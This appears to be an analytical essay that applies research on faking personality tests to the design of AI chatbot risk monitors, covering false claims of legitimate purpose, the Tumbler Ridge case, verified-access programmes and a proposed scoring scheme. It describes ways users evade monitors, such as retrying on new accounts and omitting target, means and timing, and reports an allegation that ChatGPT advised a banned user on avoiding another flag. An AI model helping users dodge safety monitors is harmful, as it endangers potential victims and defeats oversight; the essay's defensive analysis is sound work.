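As in Frankel and Kartik's model, faking does damage because people inflate their scores by different amounts, which changes the ranking. In one sample of 60 that Röhner cites, some people ranked 48 places lower when they answered honestly than when they answered as applicants. According to research that ITB Academic Tests summarises, scores from high-stakes testing still predict performance, but less well than scores from people with nothing to gain.

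### What fakers know and what they do

Applicants often overestimate how sophisticated the scoring is. Some mistakenly believe that employers prefer moderate answers or that the test checks for consistency, so they exaggerate less.

König and Jansen (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, tested how correcting applicants' mistaken beliefs about scoring affects faking. They asked 187 Swiss management assistants to complete a Big Five inventory as if applying for an advertised job, and offered 50 francs to the best 5%. Half first read a short explanation that the tester simply averages the answers for each trait, while the others read an irrelevant text. The informed group faked more on conscientiousness (d = 0.48), extraversion (0.31) and agreeableness (0.30), but the differences on the other two traits could be due to chance.

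That is a large effect for two changed paragraphs, especially since everyone in the study had already learned that "strongly agree" was the best answer to a desirable statement. Still, only 12.9% of the informed group reached the maximum score for conscientiousness, compared with 2.1% of the others, and hardly anyone reached it for any other trait. König and Jansen suggest that moral objections may have held some of them back.

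Fakers also use a wide variety of methods. Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025), in *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, analysed 533 written reports from 360 students who had faked high or low scores for an imaginary job and then explained exactly what they did. The researchers identified 22 general behaviours in four groups:

| Group of behaviours | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Working out what the test measures | 81% |
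| Drawing on something else, such as an imagined ideal employee | 21% |
| Adjusting answers to fit the goal | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 86% |

The students combined these behaviours in 137 ways, 88 of which appeared only once. Their methods also depended on whether they were faking a high or a low score. Those who wanted a low score were much more likely to mix in neutral answers, for example, so a detector built for one direction may fail in the other.

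The last row of the table is striking because nobody had warned the students that anyone would look for faking, but it probably overstates how many were thinking about detection. Röhner and colleagues counted every report of giving extreme answers only on selected items (35% of the total) as an attempt to avoid detection, and some of those students may just have been focusing on the items that mattered most. A firmer figure is the 20% of reports in which students said they had tried not to overdo it. Some chatbot users will presumably show the same restraint without having read anything about monitors.

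### Social desirability scales and score correction

A social desirability scale, or impression management scale, counts how often a person claims virtues that few people have, much like the L scale of the MMPI. An employer can treat a high scorer's other results with caution, or correct them by subtracting part of the social desirability score from each trait score.

Suppose a company subtracts half of each applicant's social desirability score from their conscientiousness score. Marta has average conscientiousness but fakes her answers, and scores one standard deviation above average on both scales. Jonas gets the same two scores by answering honestly, because he keeps his promises and returns what he borrows. The company corrects both conscientiousness scores to 0.5 standard deviations above average, which is too high for Marta and too low for Jonas.

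In a 1996 meta-analysis subtitled "The Red Herring", Ones and two colleagues found that social desirability scores partly reflect real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. The scores did not predict job performance, and personality scores corrected for them predicted it about as well as uncorrected ones. Later research, reviewed in the test publisher Hogrefe's white paper *Faking Personality Assessment*, found that such corrections either don't meaningfully improve predictions or make them worse.

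The red herring criticism is a convincing argument against these scales but weaker evidence that faking does no harm, because a scale that largely measures real virtue cannot provide much evidence about faking either way. A company that discounted what chatbot users said because they sounded too well would make the same mistake with Jonas.

### Warnings

Employers can also tell applicants beforehand that the test detects faking, that fakers face consequences or that faking is wrong. Röhner cites a 2016 study in which people faked less after being warned that they might be identified as fakers. Other studies in the same review found that some people respond to warnings with more sophisticated faking, and that warning everybody can make honest people anxious. Most tests also have no valid method of detecting faking, so the warning is a bluff that works only on people who believe it.

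*Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026) reports two studies of warnings against using AI. In the first, with 5,675 real applicants in 2024, all three kinds of warning reduced reported AI use compared with no warning. In the second, with 3,356 applicants in 2025, the researchers tested only the warning about consequences, which again reduced reported use.

Both studies relied on applicants' own reports of whether they had used AI. Applicants who had just read that using AI has consequences had a good reason to deny it, so the warning may have reduced admitted use more than actual use. A chatbot company would face the same problem if it warned users about its monitor and then counted how many still wrote something alarming.

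### Forced choice between equally flattering statements

On an ordinary inventory, an applicant can agree strongly with every desirable statement. A forced-choice inventory makes them choose between statements instead, and the designer pairs statements that are about equally flattering, so that neither is the obvious answer. For example:

- Left: "I finish tasks ahead of time." (conscientiousness)
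- Right: "I make friends easily." (extraversion)

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares developed a way to score such choices. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, use a version for graded answers, in which people indicate how much better one statement fits than the other. With only two possible answers, it works as follows. Each statement has a utility for the person, meaning how strongly it appeals to them as a description of themselves:

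utility = a × θ

Here θ is the person's level of the trait, with 0 as the average, and a is how closely the statement depends on that trait. The person compares the two utilities:

η = (utility of right − utility of left) ÷ √2

probability of choosing right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−η)

The full model also includes a threshold for each pair, set to zero here. Suppose a is 1.5 for both statements, and Ana has a conscientiousness of 1 and an extraversion of 0. If she answers honestly, η is (0 − 1.5) ÷ √2, or −1.06, so she chooses the right-hand statement 26% of the time and the left-hand one 74%.

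| How Ana answers | Utility of left | Utility of right | Chance she chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 1.5 | 0 | 74% |
| As if both traits were 1 point higher | 3.0 | 1.5 | 74% |
| As if only conscientiousness were 1 point higher | 3.0 | 0 | 89% |

If Ana exaggerates everything equally, the exaggeration cancels out, whereas on a rating scale it would have raised both scores. But if she is applying for a job in accounts and exaggerates only her conscientiousness, the format no longer protects the employer.

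Forced choice also makes it harder to compare people. Ben has a conscientiousness of 0 and an extraversion of −1. He is lower than Ana on both traits, but the gap between his two traits is the same as hers, so he also chooses the left-hand statement 74% of the time. If the tester gives a point to the trait behind each chosen statement, everyone gets the same total, and someone high on every trait can look like someone low on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with both forced-choice and ordinary measures, found that real tests have this problem to very different degrees. Scores on different traits were less correlated in the forced-choice versions, as expected if a point for one trait comes at the expense of another.

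The model can separate Ana from Ben if the test includes other kinds of pairs. Suppose "I make friends easily" is paired with "I leave tasks unfinished", which more conscientious people are less likely to agree with. Ana would choose the statement about friends 74% of the time and Ben 26%. But any applicant can see which statement looks better, and the pairs that best measure a person's absolute trait levels are often the easiest to fake.

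In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, Cao and Drasgow (2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores at low and high stakes, and found that scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher on average when the stakes were high. Scores rose least when designers had balanced the statements for desirability and used scoring that allows comparison between people. They rose more on traits that mattered for the job than on traits that didn't, as in Ana's case.

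The figure of 0.06 may make the format look better than it is. With ipsative scores, any gain on one trait is a loss on another, so the average change across all traits is close to zero however much people fake. Results for single traits are more informative. For conscientiousness, *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found a faking effect of 1.27 with ipsative formats and 0.49 with quasi-ipsative ones, in which a person's total can vary to some extent. It also found less faking in real selection than in experiments. Forced choice probably reduces faking, but a well-informed applicant can still inflate the one or two traits that decide the outcome.

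### Claims to know things that do not exist

In 2003 Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published the overclaiming technique, which asks respondents how familiar they are with various people, places and things, some of them invented. Any claim to recognise an invented item is false, and the tester can tell this without knowing anything else about the respondent.

Suppose a list has 40 real terms and 10 invented ones. Lena claims to know 24 of the real terms (60%) and one invented term (10%). Tom claims to know 36 real terms (90%) and six invented ones (60%). A simple scoring method measures accuracy by subtracting the second percentage from the first. Lena scores 50 points and Tom scores 30, so Tom's claims are a poorer guide to what he knows, even though he claims to know more.

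Some people may claim to know an invented term because they honestly mistake it for a similar real one. Hogrefe also notes that overclaiming scores tend to rise with cognitive ability, so an employer who rejected overclaimers could lose some of the most able applicants.

The technique also becomes less useful once people know about it. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Coaching about the detection methods lowered ChatGPT's overclaiming scores enough that they no longer differed meaningfully from those of the human fakers. It barely lowered impression management scores for either group. This favours the older scales, but they still aren't much use if they penalise people like Jonas.

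A person who knows that some terms are invented, but not which ones, has to claim to know fewer of them, so the technique still discourages false claims of knowledge. However, the same person can be careful on this list and fake the rest of the questionnaire as much as before.

### Response times

One approach to detecting faking uses the time people take over each answer, which computers can record. It assumes that faking changes this time, for instance because people have to work out what the employer wants. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) develops a statistical mixture model of this kind, which treats answers as coming from different unobserved processes and uses response times to help tell them apart.

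People can try to control their response times, though they find this harder than controlling their answers. Three of the 533 reports that Röhner and colleagues collected described answering quickly, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to avoid detection. Speed is also a noisy signal of faking, because a slow answer may come from a faker, a careful reader or someone who was interrupted.

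People have managed to fake the Implicit Association Test, which some psychologists thought was immune to faking. In this test, people sort words into categories by pressing keys, and their score depends on differences in their reaction times. Röhner describes an analysis of 750 participants in which those asked to fake a version that measures extraversion succeeded. Some of their behaviours changed the score as they wanted without revealing that they were faking, and others revealed the faking without helping them change the score.

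Timing may be more useful for noticing when an applicant copies questions into a chatbot. Hogrefe suggests looking for odd pauses and moments when the applicant leaves the test's browser tab, which its testing system records. It concedes that these signs never prove faking, and that AI agents that can complete a test alone may leave different traces.

### Applicants who ask a language model

Language models can fake personality tests well. Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, gave several models two such tests. GPT-4 faked better than 99.6% of students on the test that people find easy to fake, and better than 91.8% on the harder one. Most of the other models struggled with the harder test. In later experiments by Robie and colleagues, ChatGPT without coaching did not consistently fake better than working adults.

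Forced choice seems to make faking harder for models as well as people. Okada and colleagues gave nine models 50 invented personalities to play, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. Scores shifted a great deal on rating scales and much less on pairs of statements matched for desirability. The matched pairs still recovered most of each assigned personality. But the models were asked only to make a good general impression, and matching the pairs cancels out that kind of exaggeration. An applicant can instead give a model the job advertisement and ask it to favour the traits the employer wants.

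So far there is little sign of this in real scores. *Testing After ChatGPT*, by Dabdoub and Pool, compared large samples of applicants tested before and after the chatbot's release in November 2022. Changes on two cognitive tests and one personality test were close to zero and inconsistent in direction.

Models can fake personality tests, but many applicants may not use them to do so. In the 2024 study of warnings, fewer than 3% of applicants reported using generative AI alone, though up to 19% reported using it together with tools such as search engines. If 3% of applicants used a model and each gained one standard deviation, the average score would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. The model would have added even less, because many of those applicants could have faked the test without help. Reported use rose in 2025, and people probably under-report it, so average scores may not stay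 flat.

### What survives an informed respondent

The students in Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler's study had no common method of faking that a tester could block. A countermeasure therefore has to work even when the respondent understands it.

| Countermeasure | What an informed respondent can still do | Does it need a fixed questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|
| Social desirability scale | Claim fewer virtues | Yes |
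| Warning | Ignore it, if detection is known to be poor | No |
| Matched forced choice | Exaggerate only the traits that count | Yes |
| Overclaiming list | Be careful on the list and fake elsewhere | Yes |
| Response times | Prepare answers or control their pace | Yes, to know the usual time for each item |
| Questions with checkable answers | Very little, if someone checks | No |

Among the methods that need a questionnaire, matched forced choice works best against respondents who understand the method, because understanding it does not reveal a better answer to a well-matched pair. The overclaiming technique remains partly effective. Social desirability scales and response times offer little protection against someone who knows about them, and a warning offers none once the person knows it is a bluff.

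The last row comes from Hogrefe, which recommends asking how many hours of overtime someone worked last month instead of whether they take on extra work. An applicant who knows why the employer asks still has to give a number that a former manager could contradict.

Forced choice doesn't transfer directly to an AI risk monitor, because chatbot users write their own sentences and decide what to leave out. Adding forced-choice questions to the chat wouldn't help much. A user who wants to avoid an intervention cares about one thing the monitor measures, as Ana cares about conscientiousness, and would choose whichever statement sounded less like a risk. An overclaiming question would require the chatbot to present something invented as real, which would mislead honest users. Response times are even less informative in a chat, where someone may take ten minutes to reply because they are cooking.

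Warnings and checkable questions can also be used in free conversation. But a warning could frighten a suicidal user into silence, and checks work only for facts that leave a record outside the conversation, such as a job or a qualification.

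## When people seeking dangerous help claim a legitimate purpose

People who ask a chatbot about pathogens, weapons or ways into a computer network often add a mitigating statement about their purpose, such as that they are doing research, writing a novel or testing a client's security with permission. A company can check whether users work where they say they do, but not why they want the information. Claims of a legitimate purpose have changed models' answers, so people with a harmful purpose have a reason to make them too.

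People who falsely claim a legitimate purpose are adversaries in a way that people hiding suicidal thoughts are not. They find out immediately whether the claim worked and can try again if the chatbot refuses.

If a chatbot refuses a certain dangerous request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a request consistently will refuse it all 20 times, while a user who learns something from each refusal could have a better than 64% chance of succeeding.

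The company can respond by closing an account after its third refusal. The user then gets three attempts, and the chance of success falls to 14%. But a user who opens seven accounts gets 21 attempts and a 66% chance. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the company can recognise the same person on a new account.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister about what the company had known (O'Leary, 2026).

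OpenAI's automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer the case to the police, because it found no credible and imminent planning in what it could see at the time. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account and shared it with the police. The company already had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but that system had not caught the second account.

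The software flagged the first account, and people applying a threshold decided not to call the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". This allegation is compatible with O'Leary's letter, since reviewers can see signs of planning without thinking an attack is imminent.

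The letter does not show that the attacker tailored their wording to the rule. The attack came about eight months after the flag, and people who mention no date may not have chosen one.

Later reporting gives more reason to suspect strategic self-presentation on the second account. Mark Follman of Mother Jones told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed significant portions of the chat history. He reported in September that the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, received advice from it on avoiding another flag, and disguised the purpose of violent requests. But *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources, and OpenAI declined to answer his questions. The reported advice also came after the ban, so it can't explain why reviewers saw no imminent planning on the first account.

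OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The company says it was unaware of the account until after the attack. The monitor may have missed the conversations because the user gave a false purpose, or it may have flagged them and nobody connected the account to the banned user. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia has sued the company in California, and that the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the government the conversations.

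### Referral without a target, a means and a time

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that OpenAI's standard for telling the police had been an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A standard like this can push reviewers to look for specifics, such as the target, weapon and timing of a planned attack. Users can get past such a test by leaving these details out, which is easier than telling a convincing lie.

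According to O'Leary's letter, mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped OpenAI revise this standard into its current, more flexible one. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user doesn't have to discuss the target, means and timing of the violence. A person planning an attack therefore gains less by withholding these details, but more people who are only angry or writing violent fiction are at risk of a referral they don't deserve.

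O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. That may be true, but OpenAI reached this conclusion knowing what the user went on to do. A fairer test would be to mix the account with others that OpenAI banned for violence and have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the new criteria. The test would also show how many harmless users they would refer.

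The letter also dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. New criteria affect an old case only if someone reopens it. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the police.

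In the same letter, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting repeat violators and to review its automated thresholds periodically. Linking a new account to an old one requires no judgement about what the user says, including any stated purpose, but it relies on traces that people share or change. A banned user's brother may use the same computer, for example. Someone whom OpenAI banned by mistake also has an honest reason to open another account, although an appeal would be the proper route.

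### Checking who is asking

An identity check, usually with a passport or driving licence, ties an account to a real, named person but doesn't show what that person wants. It still discourages misuse, because the company can give the police a name and a banned user cannot easily get a second passport. But some honest people have no suitable document, and others, such as a journalist working on a sensitive story, may have good reasons not to hand one over.

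Checking an institutional affiliation provides more evidence, because a university or security firm has usually vetted its employees and can supervise them. But affiliation doesn't distinguish an employee who intends harm from their colleagues. Independent researchers, retired scientists and students between posts may also have a legitimate purpose but no institution to confirm it.

To see how much checking affiliations can achieve, suppose 100,000 people ask for restricted help and 100 of them intend harm. Suppose also that half of the honest people can prove a suitable affiliation, and that 5% of those who intend harm can too.

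| | Intend harm | Honest | Share who intend harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.10% |
| Proved an affiliation | 5 | 49,950 | 0.01% |
| Did not | 95 | 49,950 | 0.19% |

Passing the check is good evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. Since more than 99.8% of the people who fail are honest, failing is poor evidence of danger. A company can reasonably give verified users more help, but would be mistaken to treat everyone else as a suspect.

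### Access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic have built programmes on this principle. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and users who pass a review get fewer refusals in one field. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI has two tiers for cybersecurity, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It has separate arrangements for the life sciences, including the one described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

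| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems | Organisations | Also evidence of a security programme or testing business |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | The same for critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government |
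| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Organisations and adult individuals | Identity, trustworthiness and intended use |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing | Organisations | The same factors, applied to the organisation |
| OpenAI biology access | Biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and a purpose that fits the institution's mission |

These checks mostly concern the applicant, but the danger depends on the individual request. A real penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems with permission) can use the model to attack a network whose owner never agreed. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Both companies still rely largely on the user's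 word about the system they are testing. To have a chance of noticing a false claim afterwards, Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data and, by default, requires human review of automated safety flags.

A verified account is also worth stealing or borrowing. Individuals who want Daybreak need a paid plan and a physical security key that nobody can copy, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. Their identity check includes a government ID, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. The key makes it harder for a thief to sign in from elsewhere, but it can't stop the owner from asking questions for someone else.

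Many skilled and honest people fall outside the higher tiers. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not its Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised industry credential must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers and evidence of recent client work, so a new one cannot qualify however good its staff are. Individuals generally can't apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI turns down under-18s for individual access, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks. The checks can also wrongly grant access. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply after it found a technical fault in its verification process.

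Like users in a chat, unsuccessful applicants can try again. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Unlike a better story in a chat, which a user can simply invent, a better application needs something another party can confirm, such as an entry in a public register.

The biology programmes place more of the responsibility on institutions. OpenAI's application form asks a representative to attest that the organisation has controls against misuse by its own staff, and requires the organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A false statement is a material breach of contract. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in violation of the terms. These terms work like the penalties in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, because they increase the consequences of a lie that OpenAI later discovers.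 They should influence a university with money and a reputation to lose, but will have less effect on an employee who doesn't care what happens to the university.

Biologists without such an institution have few options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives more detailed answers about research that could also be misused, but it is limited to select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a verified security researcher is still subject to Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards.

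Someone also has to vouch for the people inside an institution. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan that only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution can qualify for. Once verified, the investigator can add the lab's researchers. This kind of arrangement saves a lot of paperwork, but the company must trust the investigator's judgement about people it has never checked.

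### What an account has done before

A company can look at past requests instead of credentials. OpenAI does this for GPT-5, according to its developer guide. The system sorts requests by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets an error and a warning email. If these requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

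Developers can attach a safety identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address, so that OpenAI can block one user alone. The identifiers are optional, but without them a whole organisation can lose access because of one person's behaviour. OpenAI also tells developers that they need their own controls to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

An account's history shows what came from it, without the user having to explain anything. It doesn't show who was typing, and a new account has no history, so a clean record is weaker evidence than a bad one. A monitor with memory across conversations can also detect when a user's stated purpose changes from one day to the next, but only while it can link the conversations to the same person.

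Honest specialists do badly under such a system because their work looks dangerous. Suppose a toxicologist asks 50 legitimate questions a week and the classifier wrongly marks 2% of them as high-risk, an average of one false flag a week. A company that closed accounts after three flags would typically close the toxicologist's within a month. If it required three flags in a single week, the toxicologist would have an 8% chance of losing the account in any given week and about a 99% chance over a year. The looser rule would also give a patient adversary more attempts. A warning before the block helps honest users, who can contact the company, but according to OpenAI's guide, the company currently cannot unblock an individual identifier.

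### Limits on the answer itself

The remaining option is to treat some help as too dangerous to give, whatever purpose the user states. OpenAI's life science programme gives vetted institutions more detail but still blocks content associated with weaponisation. In every cybersecurity tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", which applies only to users who reveal their intent. The other prohibitions concern the task itself, which is harder to disguise because the user has to reveal something about it to get help.

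If a company refuses certain kinds of help to everyone, it doesn't need to verify anything about the user. The weakness of such a limit is that the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. A defender may need to reproduce an attack to confirm that a repair works, and a harmful project can consist of requests that each look routine. A broad limit shuts out some legitimate researchers whatever evidence they offer, while a narrow one leaves the company to judge purpose for everything it still permits.

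The stated purpose can still help the company decide what to include in an answer. A novelist who asks about a poison needs a believable scene, with the right symptoms and a plausible detective, but not a dose or a method of preparation. The chatbot can help with the scene and leave out those details without knowing whether the novel is real. An honest novelist loses very little, and the dose is kept from anyone who invented the novel to get it. This works less well for a toxicologist, whose work may depend on the dose.

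## Scoring that does not depend on reassuring words

A company that clears users because they sound safe will wrongly clear some once users learn what sounds safe. It can instead base the score mainly on things users can't change without giving up what they came for. The five-step design below does this. OpenAI already uses or has announced parts of it, one step comes from clinical interviews and hiring tests, and the rest is a proposal.

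| Step | Deployed or announced by OpenAI | Borrowed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score what users ask for and do | Automated detection based on content and behaviour | Proposed: leave reassuring self-description out |
| 2. Set a floor that a mitigating statement cannot lower | Limits on some answers, whatever the reason for asking | Proposed: a minimum score |
| 3. Look for corroboration over time | Notes on earlier warning signs | Proposed: lower the score as corroboration accumulates |
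| 4. Ask open follow-up questions | – | Borrowed from clinical interviews and hiring tests |
| 5. Show a reviewer the score with and without the statement | Human review in context | Proposed: the second score |

A fictional user called Ruth tells a chatbot on Monday night that she has hardly slept for weeks and that her family would manage better without her. On Wednesday she opens a new conversation and asks how much of a medicine she keeps at home would be dangerous. She adds that the question is for her nursing course and that she is fine. Both of these reassurances may be true, or only one, or neither.

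### Step one: requests and behaviour

Ruth's score is the monitor's estimate of the chance that she is at acute risk. It starts at the base rate from the earlier example, 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose people at acute risk are 40 times as likely as others to write a message like Monday's, and five times as likely to ask Wednesday's question. If the two are independent, the odds become 200 to 999 (1 × 40 × 5 = 200), a score of 16.7%.

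Suppose also that the company reviews any score of 5% or more. Monday's message alone would give 3.8% and Wednesday's question alone 0.5%, so the company reviews Ruth's case only because the monitor combines the two. Before users knew about the clearing rule, its statement had a likelihood ratio of 0.17. If the monitor had also counted Ruth's reassurances at that ratio, her score would have fallen to about 3%, too low for a review.

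The monitor should count Monday's message even though it is also self-description, because people who want to avoid an intervention have little reason to invent evidence that they need one. The same reasoning applies when users say they are children. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers using accounts registered to adults told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing. Few adults would claim to be 13 to get a more restricted product, so the claim deserved more weight than it apparently got.

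Separating what users say about themselves from what they ask for can be difficult. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The chatbot should list common methods without detailed instructions, but refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. If the monitor ignores the claim to run a shop, the question is still about prevention, and the same general answer is reasonable. OpenAI concedes that a thief could use the answer too, but treats this as misuse by the person, for which it can act against the account.

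A company that leaves reassurance out before its users have learned its clearing rule gives up a large reduction in false alarms for protection it needs later. While the rule in the earlier example was secret, it removed 60% of the false alarms and only 10% of the true ones. Step one also does nothing about a person who hides everything. If Ruth had kept Monday's thoughts to herself, her score would be 0.5%.

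### Step two: a floor

The company can give Ruth's statements a little weight, since the best weight in Frankel and Kartik's model was low but above zero. At the ratio of 0.88 from the example with informed users, her statements would lower her score from 16.7% to about 15%. The floor prevents statements from lowering a score below 5%, so a user who starts at 5.2% would still get the closer look.

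The floor also applies to the reply. The chatbot doesn't tell Ruth the dangerous amount, whether or not she is a nursing student. If she is, this delays her by a few minutes. The chatbot can still take her course seriously, explain how nurses check a dose, point her to her course materials, and ask how she has slept since Monday.

OpenAI has announced floors of this second kind. From late 2026, ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them. According to Constantin, OpenAI wrote that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to spot warning signs. OpenAI's Model Spec also rules out giving a precise recipe for an illegal drug "regardless of context".

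An example in the Model Spec shows why a floor has to ignore self-description. A user says he is a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the chatbot to change his mind about a political candidate. The chatbot may give him general arguments but not ones tailored to a man like him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target.

The same document tells the model to assume the best when a request is ambiguous. The two rules are compatible if the floor covers only severe harm. If it covered every awkward subject, users would have no reason to explain themselves, and the chatbot would give worse answers to people with ordinary questions.

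Even a narrow floor affects people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's limits on past attacks cover details that are available elsewhere online, so they inconvenience historians without keeping the details from a determined attacker. The same objection applies to Ruth's question if the answer is on the medicine's leaflet. A floor is easiest to justify when the chatbot would add something that isn't readily available, though declining to answer Ruth also gives the chatbot a chance to ask why she wants to know.

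### Step three: corroboration over time

Ruth's account shows that since September she has asked about anatomy, drug calculations and how to write up a hospital placement. These questions are better evidence that she is taking a nursing course than anything she could add on Wednesday, because she asked them before she had a reason to prove anything.

Nursing students have an ordinary reason to ask about dangerous doses. Suppose that among them, people at acute risk are only 1.5 times as likely as others to ask Wednesday's question, instead of five times. The odds fall to 40 × 1.5 = 60 to 999, a score of 5.7%. This is consistent with the floor, which only stops her statements from lowering the score, because the reduction comes from her record.

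The score remains above 5% because the course explains the question but not Monday's message. Nursing students can be suicidal, so confirming a user's stated purpose is not enough to close the case. If Ruth writes nothing similar over the following weeks, the company could give Monday's message less weight, since suicidal thoughts come and go. But it should do so slowly, because she may just have stopped mentioning them.

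A message sent on Monday can affect Wednesday's score only if something carries it from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries for this purpose, which are short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they are not meant as general long-term memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

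OpenAI also changed how it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within a single conversation. It then measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations that simulated high-risk situations.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

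The second row is for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The gains in the first row presumably come from the new training, since the summaries carry information between conversations. OpenAI gave no starting points, so all four figures are hard to interpret. If they are relative improvements, a gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Factuality is more worrying because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. A false statement by the user could do the same. A summary should therefore record that Ruth said she is a nursing student, rather than that she is one, or the next conversation would start from her unverified claim as though it were a fact.

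OpenAI also found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to make ordinary conversations worse. But all of these tests were internal and involved risk that becomes clearer over time. OpenAI did not report any tests with users who knew about the summaries and tried to conceal their risk. The summaries rely on something worrying the user wrote earlier, so they would have nothing to record for a user who is careful from the start.

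OpenAI describes the summaries as a reason for more caution, so letting good evidence lower a score is still a proposal. In October the company became more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused.

Relying on a user's history can delay help. The Youth AI Safety Institute opened more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts, and its testers used them to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. The testers received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, which suggested to the institute that alerts depend on history and not on how serious a message is. The test was small, and it can't show whether the software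 or the human reviewers held the alerts back. History can help to interpret an ambiguous question, but an explicit disclosure should count in full immediately, even if a teenager says she wants to die on her first day using the account.

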